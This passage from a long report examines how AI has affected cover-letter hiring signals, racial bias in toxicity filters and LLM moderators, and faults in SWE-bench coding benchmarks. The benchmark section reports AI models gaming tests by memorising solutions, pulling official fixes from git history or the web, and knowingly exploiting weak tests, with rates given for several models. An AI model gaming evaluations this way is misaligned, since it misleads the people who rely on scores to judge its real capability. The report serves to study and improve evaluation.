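The subtraction removes any other change that affected all letters equally. The method assumes that, without the tool, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the tool arrived, so Cui and colleagues also had to assume that any difference in GPT-4's effect on the two groups had settled by then.

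Access to the tool raised average tailoring by 19 percent, and freelancers who had written the most generic letters gained most. It also raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2 percent, though Cui and colleagues describe this result as not robust. Freelancers compete for the same jobs, so some of the difference may come from freelancers without the tool losing callbacks.

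The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51.8 percent after the launch (an early version of the paper reported 51 percent). It weakened even for letters written without the tool, so freelancers who still did their own tailoring got less credit for it. It weakened more among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed sooner that the letters had changed.

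The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which is based on past work and reviews, rose by 22 percent. This estimate is less settled because the rise was about 5 percent in the early version. Both results compare the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group for comparison, so GPT-4 and other chatbots may account for part of them.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs that led to a hire or the number that freelancers completed. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the hiring rate fell by only 1.5 percent and the main change was in who got the work.

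### Letters in ordinary hiring

Freelancer.com is an unusual labour market. According to Galdin in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, its employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes and almost never know the applicants. The letters in the coding sample averaged 89 words before ChatGPT's release and about 111 afterwards. A graduate applying to a bank writes a much longer letter and usually has an interview before getting an offer, so that letter may matter less or convey different things.

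*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on ordinary hiring. They had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and gave a randomly chosen group access to ChatGPT. The firms' recruiters, who did not know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT 0.22 standard deviations higher. The improvement was mostly in the introductions and closings, and weaker applicants gained the most.

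ChatGPT had no detectable effect on how likely recruiters were to offer an interview. Their decisions depended most on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing, and ChatGPT did not significantly improve their ratings of either. It reduced grammatical errors by more than a third but made the words longer and the letters harder to read. The students used GPT-3.5 in spring 2024, and current models may be much better at writing about motivation.

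The experiment did not track anyone's performance in a job, so it can't show whether the letters had ever predicted it. There is little other evidence that they did in ordinary hiring, so some employers may have lost a measure that never worked well. Letters may also have had a second purpose, since *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*, an opinion article by a Wharton economist in Knowledge at Wharton, points out that applicants use them to show interest in a job. Someone applying to a hundred employers would not have spent an evening on each letter, but a chatbot can now write the letters for them.

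### Who is at fault

The AI tool did what its users asked. The platform provided the tool to freelancers, and using it broke no rule, unlike using a chatbot for a take-home essay where that is banned. Each freelancer had a reason to use it, even if they would all have been better off without it, because a generic letter would look bad next to tailored ones. Letting the tool invent experience would deceive the employer, but tailoring a letter to the job is not deceptive in itself.

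Employers were somewhat justified in relying on cover letters before 2023, and they began to adjust within about a month of the tool's launch. Employers who still treat a polished letter as proof of effort are less justified.

Freelancer.com is more responsible for the problem than the employers or freelancers, because it made tailoring a letter take almost no effort and knew which letters its tool had written, but did not tell employers. But withholding the tool would probably only have delayed the problem. In Galdin and Silbert's monthly estimates, the value of tailoring started to fall after ChatGPT's release, several months before the platform had its own tool. Labelling the tool's letters would also have encouraged freelancers to paste in text from a different chatbot.

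### What could replace the letter

Employers on Freelancer.com have already turned to reputation, which is harder to fake because it takes completed jobs and satisfied customers. In Galdin and Silbert's data, reputation predicted five-star completion both before and after ChatGPT. But newcomers have no reputation, and a good letter had been one of their few ways to compete. Applicants who had never been hired on the platform sent 21 percent of applications in the later period, up from 13 percent.

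Applicants could instead be required to disclose their use of AI. Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested this with 401 recruiters, each of whom rated five of the students' letters. Some recruiters learned which letters were written with ChatGPT, while others learned only that some were. Those with full information gave higher ratings to the best letters written without ChatGPT and were more likely to invite their writers to an interview. They did not mark down the letters written with ChatGPT.

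Disclosure would be hard to enforce. When the recruiters guessed which letters involved ChatGPT, they were right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. If employers favour unaided letters, applicants have a reason to lie about how they wrote them. According to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026), Till Wicker, one of the researchers, doubts that mandatory disclosure would work and suggests short introductory interviews.

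There is better evidence for interviews, since structured ones are among the best predictors of job performance. Their main drawback is the time they take, which AI interviewers could reduce. BNP Paribas Fortis' *AI on the Labour Market* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in which either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each of 70,000 applicants. With the AI interviewer, 12 percent more applicants got offers, 18 percent more started work and 17 percent more stayed at least 30 days. The last two figures are almost the same, so new staff were not noticeably more likely to leave in the first month. The experiment compared AI interviews only with human ones, so it does not show how much better either is than a cover letter.

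Other replacements have had less testing. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, when applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators wanted 6 to 9 percent more of the costlier kinds of evidence, such as background checks. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial hires, which would let employers judge the work itself. A trial would give newcomers a chance to prove themselves, but an employer with 60 applicants could afford to try only a few and would still need a way to choose them.

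## Toxicity filters and the labels behind them

A website that hides a comment for being offensive has no later outcome to check, as an employer does with a new recruit, so developers judge the software that flags comments by how well it agrees with people. For years the standard tool was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" a text is. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

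Researchers have known since 2019 that toxicity filters wrongly flag African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, more often than other English. The labels the filters learned from are part of the reason, but probably not all of it.

### How a toxicity filter is made

1. Developers collect posts, often by searching for words on a list of slurs, because a random sample would contain little abuse.
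2. Several paid annotators read each post, usually without knowing who wrote it or what came before it, and choose a label such as "offensive".
3. The developers keep the label that most of the annotators chose.
4. They train a classifier to predict that label from the text. It gives each new post a score, typically between 0 and 1.
5. They compare its predictions with the labels on posts they held back from training.
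6. Whoever uses the filter picks a score above which it will hide a post or send it to a person.

The comparison in step 5 can't reveal a mistake that the annotators share, which is also the weakness of checking essay software against human marks. Perspective's labels also did not match its published definition. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met only one of these two conditions.

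Researchers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from language models' training data, to label new datasets, and to grade the resulting models. A model that shared Perspective's faults would get a good grade. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, so grades could change even when the models had not. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed too.

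### False flags for African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that many developers had used for training. The smaller had 24,783 tweets containing terms from an online list of hate speech, and at least three annotators had labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The larger had about 100,000 tweets, with labels including "hateful" and "abusive".

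The collections did not record the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect. They used a program trained on 60 million tweets matched with census data to identify which words are more common where more Black or white people live. The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35).

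The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it applied a label that the annotators had not.

| Label the classifier wrongly applied | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found a similar pattern in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five datasets and ran them on millions of other tweets. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 17.3 percent of tweets by users of African American English offensive, compared with 6.5 percent of tweets by users of white-aligned English. Feminist and anti-racist activists had annotated one of the other datasets, but the classifier trained on it still flagged tweets by users of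 African American English as sexist almost twice as often, so careless crowdworkers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

How developers choose tweets can also create bias. Davidson and colleagues point out that some terms on the hate speech list are common in African American English, so searching for them brings in many harmless tweets in that dialect alongside real abuse.

Some of the gap could also be real, if one group of users wrote more abuse. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the form of the n-word ending in "-a", the classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled 57.8 percent of tweets in African American English as hate speech, and 64.5 percent of the others. But among tweets with a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the larger collection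 labelled tweets in African American English as hate speech 2.7 times as often as the others.

### Telling annotators who probably wrote a tweet

Sap and colleagues also tested the annotators directly. They paid online workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five judgements per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English.

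| What the workers saw | "Yes, it could offend someone" | "Yes, it offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were personally offended.

This result points to the labels because the judgements changed while the text stayed the same, and no classifier was involved. A filter trained on the first group's answers would learn to label more of these tweets offensive than one trained on the third group's, however good the classifier was. Most annotators of the original datasets had been in the first group's position, whereas someone reading a friend's tweet usually knows who wrote it.

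However, the researchers also told the second and third groups that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. Some workers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, or avoided one that might look prejudiced. An experiment that revealed the dialect without this advice would be more convincing. The result also doesn't show that the lower rates are correct.

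Annotators' beliefs also matter, but mostly for a different error, which is failing to flag racist posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were only slightly more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist (0.09), and their beliefs did not predict how offensive they found those posts. Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in their ratings of the posts in African American English either.

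These posts contained no swearing, so they may have left out the words that cause most false flags. A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, included such words, and its conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as somewhat more offensive. The evidence that prejudice makes annotators miss racism is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them object to the dialect.

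### Copying a bias or exaggerating it

A classifier can also exaggerate a weak pattern in its labels. Suppose annotators call 60 of 100 tweets in a dialect offensive, and nothing in the text helps the classifier tell which 60. It will make the fewest mistakes by flagging all 100. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the best possible classifier can turn a minimal imbalance into a large one when the categories are hard to separate. In experiments with images, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification occurred mainly when a group was easier to recognise than the category the classifier had to predict. This may apply to toxicity filters, since spelling often reveals a dialect but whether a tweet is offensive depends on context.

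The false flags in Sap and colleagues' 2019 study suggest that the classifiers did more than reproduce the annotators' labels. The annotators had not labelled those posts offensive, so a perfect copy of their labels would have contained no false flags. The labels linked dialect with offence, and the classifiers seem to have relied on that link when their predictions were uncertain.

The dialect estimates may also have inflated the gap. They correlated at only 0.21 with Twitter users' self-reported race, and Davidson and colleagues warn that the program may recognise the dialect partly by the same words that annotators consider abusive. When Sap and colleagues used self-reported race instead, the classifier trained on the smaller collection gave Black users' tweets an average 20.0 percent probability of being offensive, and white users' tweets 13.5 percent. With estimated dialect, the figures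 were 38.7 and 18.5 percent. The gap was smaller with self-reported race but remained, even though many Black users do not tweet in the dialect.

To separate copying from exaggeration, researchers could take one random sample of posts and get three judgements on each: the ordinary annotators' label, the classifier's prediction, and a verdict from experts who know the dialect and can see the conversation. Let G be the percentage of posts in the dialect that someone calls offensive, minus the percentage of other posts. Then

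G(classifier) − G(experts) = [G(labels) − G(experts)] + [G(classifier) − G(labels)]

The first bracket is the bias the annotators added, and the second is the bias the classifier added. If the experts found no gap, the labels had a gap of 20 points, and the classifier had a gap of 30, then two-thirds of the bias would come from the labels. Nobody outside Jigsaw can calculate this for Perspective's original training data, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were or how they worked.

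Changing the labels while keeping the model gives a partial answer. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the new version of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84 percent of the changes they checked.

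A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7 percent of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8 percent. The best method that did not change the labels wrongly flagged 13.7 percent. On a separate set of tweets whose authors' race was known, the gap in flagging rates between Black and white authors fell from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points.

Relabelling tweets as harmless would make almost any classifier flag fewer of them, so these drops alone don't prove the new labels were better. But the labels seem to account for part of the gap. The rest could come from labels that Zhou and colleagues did not correct, the classifier, or real differences in what people wrote.

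### When people disagree about what is offensive

Experts may not agree either. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, two workers agreed 76 percent of the time on whether a tweet could offend someone. Some of the disagreements were probably careless mistakes, but in others both people may have been right about what offended them, in which case no single label can be correct for both.

Majority vote is the usual solution. It is cheap and removes some careless errors, but it treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous verdict and can discard all of a minority's judgments. If 13 percent of annotators speak a dialect and developers assign five at random to each post, speakers will form a majority on only about 2 percent of posts. Recruiting more of them might help, but the lack of a difference between Black and white annotators suggests it would not be enough.

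Developers can instead train a model to predict how each annotator would respond, as *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests. A moderator might then learn that a post would offend 60 percent of readers but hardly anyone who speaks the dialect. This keeps information that is lost in a vote, but the moderator still has to decide whose reaction counts. The method also requires personal data about annotators, which Hartmann and colleagues consider a privacy risk.

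A third option is to ask annotators whether a post breaks a written rule, such as a ban on attacking people for their religion, rather than whether it offends them. This seems the fairest standard for removing posts, because users can read the rule and challenge a decision. It doesn't guarantee consistent labels, since the annotators for both collections in the 2019 study had detailed definitions and their labels were still biased against the dialect. Separate predictions for different groups would still help a platform find posts that its rule doesn't settle.

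### Language models as moderators

Language models make written policies more practical, because a platform can put its rules in the prompt instead of paying for new labels. The latest models are also much better than the old filters on some tests. HateCheck tests hate speech detectors on short sentences, including harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that four systems tested in 2021 got only about 18 to 40 percent of those harmless uses right. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran all of HateCheck on four recent Chinese language models for *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). All four scored above 95 percent on the average of their accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones.

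Those high averages hid an inconsistency. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group they mentioned. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about six other groups. It classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The definition did not mention immigration status, and the model then missed more hateful sentences about immigrants, sometimes citing the omission in its explanation.

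Giving a model a written policy can therefore change its decisions without making it apply the policy evenly. HateCheck gives the identical sentences the same label, so its labels can't explain why the model treated them differently. The fault is in the model, though biased text or labels in its training data may have caused it.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts that members of the groups concerned had judged. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the systems' agreement with these judgements ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 and was lowest for the n-word.

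The comparison was somewhat harsh. The annotators were asked to suppose the author belonged to the group, which a moderation system often can't know. One of the systems was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Written definitions helped some models and made others worse. When Chance and Chang told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more lenient towards real abuse.

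There is less evidence on how language models moderate African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier of the older kind, scored the dialect as 1.8 times as toxic on average. Studies of newer models have mostly looked at other tasks:

- Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They matched human preferences about 4 percent less accurately on African American English and often preferred the mainstream version of a text.
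- *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that a GPT model failed to detect joy about four times as often in texts with many features of the dialect.
- In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models tended to continue a text in standard English even when it had begun in the dialect. Grammar such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly.

None of these studies measured false flags for toxicity. But they show that dialect still affects how models read and judge a text, so a platform should test for this effect before using a model as a moderator.

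### Measuring errors on a platform

A filter's accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to how many of its removals will be wrong, because hateful posts are rare on a real platform. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) ranked tweets by a model's hate score and found about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2 percent. If 1 percent of tweets were hateful, removing that top 3.2 percent would delete 3,200 of every 100,000 tweets, of which about 500 would be hateful. More than five out of six removals would be mistakes, and about half the hateful tweets would remain online.

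Even in the top 0.5 percent, an average of 38 percent of tweets were aggressive or profane but did not attack a protected group. This resembles the confusion in the older datasets, where swearing and hate speech often had similar labels. The study concludes that fully automatic moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss a lot of hate speech. Using models to choose which posts human moderators see first avoids many wrong removals, but it requires enough moderators. At the staffing levels that platforms reported, moderation could substantially reduce people's exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

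A platform can't work out its error rates from successful appeals, just as error rates in test scoring can't be worked out from schools' challenges. The platform needs people to review random samples of removed and remaining posts, with separate results for each language and dialect. Outsiders have trouble checking this work because, as Hartmann and colleagues report, platforms have restricted researchers' access to data since 2024.

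## Coding benchmarks with faulty tests

People can reasonably disagree about whether a post is offensive, but code seems easier to judge because a computer can run it and check the result. AI companies have so far relied heavily on automated tests to compare models' programming ability, most often with a benchmark called SWE-bench. In 2026 OpenAI audited two versions of it and found that many of the tests rejected correct code or accepted incomplete code. Some models also had the answers in their training data, and others looked them up during the test.

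### How a past bug fix becomes a test

SWE-bench came out in 2023. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Each task is based on an "issue", such as a bug report, that the project's programmers have already resolved.

1. The benchmark's creators collect the issue, the code change that resolved it, and the tests that the programmers added with that change.
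2. They restore the project's code to its state just before the fix.
3. The model reads the issue and edits the old code. It does not see the tests.
4. A grading program runs two sets of tests on the result. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the model has not broken anything else.
5. The model gets credit for the task only if every test passes.

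The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fix. SWE-bench uses them to judge any proposed fix, which is a different purpose and needs its own evidence of validity.

OpenAI knew that some of the original tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had software developers review 1,699 of them, with three people checking each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon began quoting scores on this version whenever they released a model.

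### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

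| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the task does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One of the over-strict tasks comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint also draws diagrams of a program's structure, and a user had complained that the diagrams ignored "type hints", which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The programmers who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load it by name. The task description doesn't include that name. A model could fix the diagrams exactly as the user wanted and still fail, because the test file crashes if no function has that name.

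A task from the mathematics library sympy illustrates the second fault. The original change fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI does not say how these faults affect the highest possible score, but the effect can be roughly calculated from its figures. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500, so a perfectly competent programmer who failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent.

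This ceiling is approximate. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a solver might pass a few by luck or by following the project's usual naming habits. OpenAI may also have overestimated the number of faults. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95 percent, though Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

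These faults matter more as models improve. When the best models solved a third of the tasks, most failures were real and the benchmark still separated strong models from weak ones. When models solve 80 percent, a large share of the remaining failures may come from faulty tests, and a model can gain several points by satisfying unstated requirements.

### Evidence that models remembered the answers

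A model that passes the pylint task has either guessed the function's name or learned it elsewhere. One such pass means little, but many suggest contamination.

OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. An honest solver with a one-in-ten chance on each of the 82 faulty tasks would pass about eight. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this option around version 4.1 or 4.2.

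This is a mild form of contamination. GPT-5.2 seems to have known Django's release notes, as an experienced Django programmer might, and it could have known them without seeing the benchmark or the original fix. That knowledge still gave it an advantage over a model that could write equally good code but didn't know what name the tests expected.

OpenAI then looked for stronger evidence. It had GPT-5 question three models about every task, with up to 15 rounds of questions. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail:

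- GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for one task after seeing a short snippet of its description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled the description and the fix of another task when it had only the task's ID.

GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the most serious cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model had memorised. The results therefore show that models had seen some answers, but not how many points this added to their scores.

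Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent, well above the 84 percent ceiling. Even if Mythos solved all 418 tasks that OpenAI had not found faulty, it must also have passed more than 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty.

Anthropic saw some signs that Mythos had memorised solutions. In one task, Mythos worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the helper functions from the original fix. To estimate the effect of memorisation, Anthropic had a model compare every solution with the original and removed tasks where the match looked suspicious. At the main setting, this reduced Mythos's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement.

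That is good evidence about the improvement, but it doesn't explain how Mythos passed so many faulty tasks. A model could remember a single name such as `get_annotation` without copying enough of the fix to look suspicious. Mythos may also have been better at inferring what a project's programmers would want, or OpenAI's engineers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible.

### Faults in SWE-Bench Pro

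In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public version has 731 tasks from 11 projects, in several programming languages. Each task includes a list of requirements and the names of any new functions, which should prevent failures like the one in the pylint task. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

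OpenAI also audited this benchmark and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter didn't flag.

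Some of the broken tasks had over-strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which can cause wrong rejections. Others had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agents judged this to be so in 4.1 percent. Because these faults can raise or lower a score, the audit doesn't imply a simple ceiling like the one for SWE-bench Verified.

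One task, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off for particular users, has tests that require incorrect code. The programmers added a rule called "is not one of", which should be true when a value is missing from a list, but by mistake they made it work exactly like "is one of". Their tests contained the same mistake. The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the rule should return "true", but the test passes only if it returns "false". The project later corrected this, but the benchmark had already taken the old tests, so a model fails the task if it follows the instructions correctly.

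Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work, and that the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together, these make up two-thirds of the original 731 tasks, but this doesn't mean two-thirds of the grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to stop the grading program from running tests unrelated to the task.

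The repairs give direct evidence that the tests had wrongly rejected solutions, because they changed the benchmark and not the models. In a task from the security scanner vuls, a program had to report an application's name from its folder, "Sample.app". The tests expected "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to remove ".app". No system had passed this task before the engineers added that detail to the instructions, and all five systems they tried afterwards passed.

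Weak tests are harder to find because a wrong pass looks like a success. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *UTBoost* that the original SWE-bench often accepted changes that did not resolve the issue. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports the same problem in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, where the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks accepted code that did not do what the task required. In one task, a security option meant to reject untrusted commands rejected only the two that the tests tried. The study searched for such loopholes, so 23 percent is not an estimate of how often models pass this way in practice.

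### Whether projects would accept the code

Even fault-free tests cover only part of what a software project's maintainers look for. They decide whether to accept a change, and also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR compared maintainers' decisions with SWE-bench Verified's test results. This comparison works as a check of the tests' predictive validity, with the maintainers' decisions as the outcome.

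METR recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human changes, without knowing which changes came from people. For each change, they said whether they would merge it into the project.

The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human changes, although the projects had merged all of them. Part of any rejection rate therefore reflects differences in taste, or standards that have changed since. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent.

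After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than with the maintainers. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The maintainers' reasons point to two different weaknesses in the tests. Some changes did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed the kind of error they were meant to catch. Other changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. This is a case of what Messick calls construct underrepresentation.

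METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and then revises the code. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks and might have recognised some of the human changes.

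METR found little sign that tests were rejecting valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected change in only one task. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked only at tasks that o3 often failed. METR's 27 tasks were neither a random sample nor chosen for being difficult. A maintainer might also reject a change for a different reason than the tests did, such as poor style instead of a wrong function name.

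A benchmark that overstates every model's usefulness could still rank the models correctly, just as inflated take-home marks can keep students in roughly the right order. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) provides some newer evidence that this may not hold for coding. It reports results from a benchmark that gives one score for working code and another that also accounts for design and taste.

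| Model | Working code | Working code that also meets the quality standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.5 led by ten points when code was scored only on whether it worked, but trailed by thirteen when quality also counted. A company that looked only at the first score could choose the wrong programming assistant. However, the second score depends on a judge of "taste", which could also be flawed.

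Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has built a benchmark that grades code by criteria from open-source maintainers. The best model scored 45.5 percent in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). That score is a weighted average over many criteria, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45.5 percent of the model's work.

### Copying the fix from the project's history

SWE-bench also has a flaw outside its tests. Each task gives the model a copy of the project together with its history in Git, a program that stores old versions of code. The history should stop just before the fix, but in many copies it continued, so a model could find the official solution with a single command. A model with internet access could also find the solution on GitHub.

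In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the AI coding tool company Cursor, measured how often a model retrieved an existing fix. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. The model had found the fix on the web in 57 percent of the attempts and in the project's history in 9 percent. It had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts.

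Cursor then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63 percent of 87.1), but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. It could evidently pass most of those tasks another way, by solving them or remembering the answer. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed, and that it still passed 237 of those after they blocked GitHub.

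The effect also varies between models:

- Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, found that access to the later history inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9 percent for the affected models.
- When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by less than one point.
- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested eight models on a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages. None scored higher after the researchers removed the later history, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points.

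The people who ran these tests share the blame, since they left the answers where the models could find them. Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, deletes the later history and blocks the internet. Using an existing fix is also not obviously wrong, since a programmer at work who discovered that someone had already solved the problem would be foolish to ignore the solution.

But models given much the same opportunity have behaved very differently, which suggests that part of the cause lies in the model. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined attempts that had passed SWE-Bench Pro. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that could affect its grade. In most violations, the agent found the official solution in the project's history.

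| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

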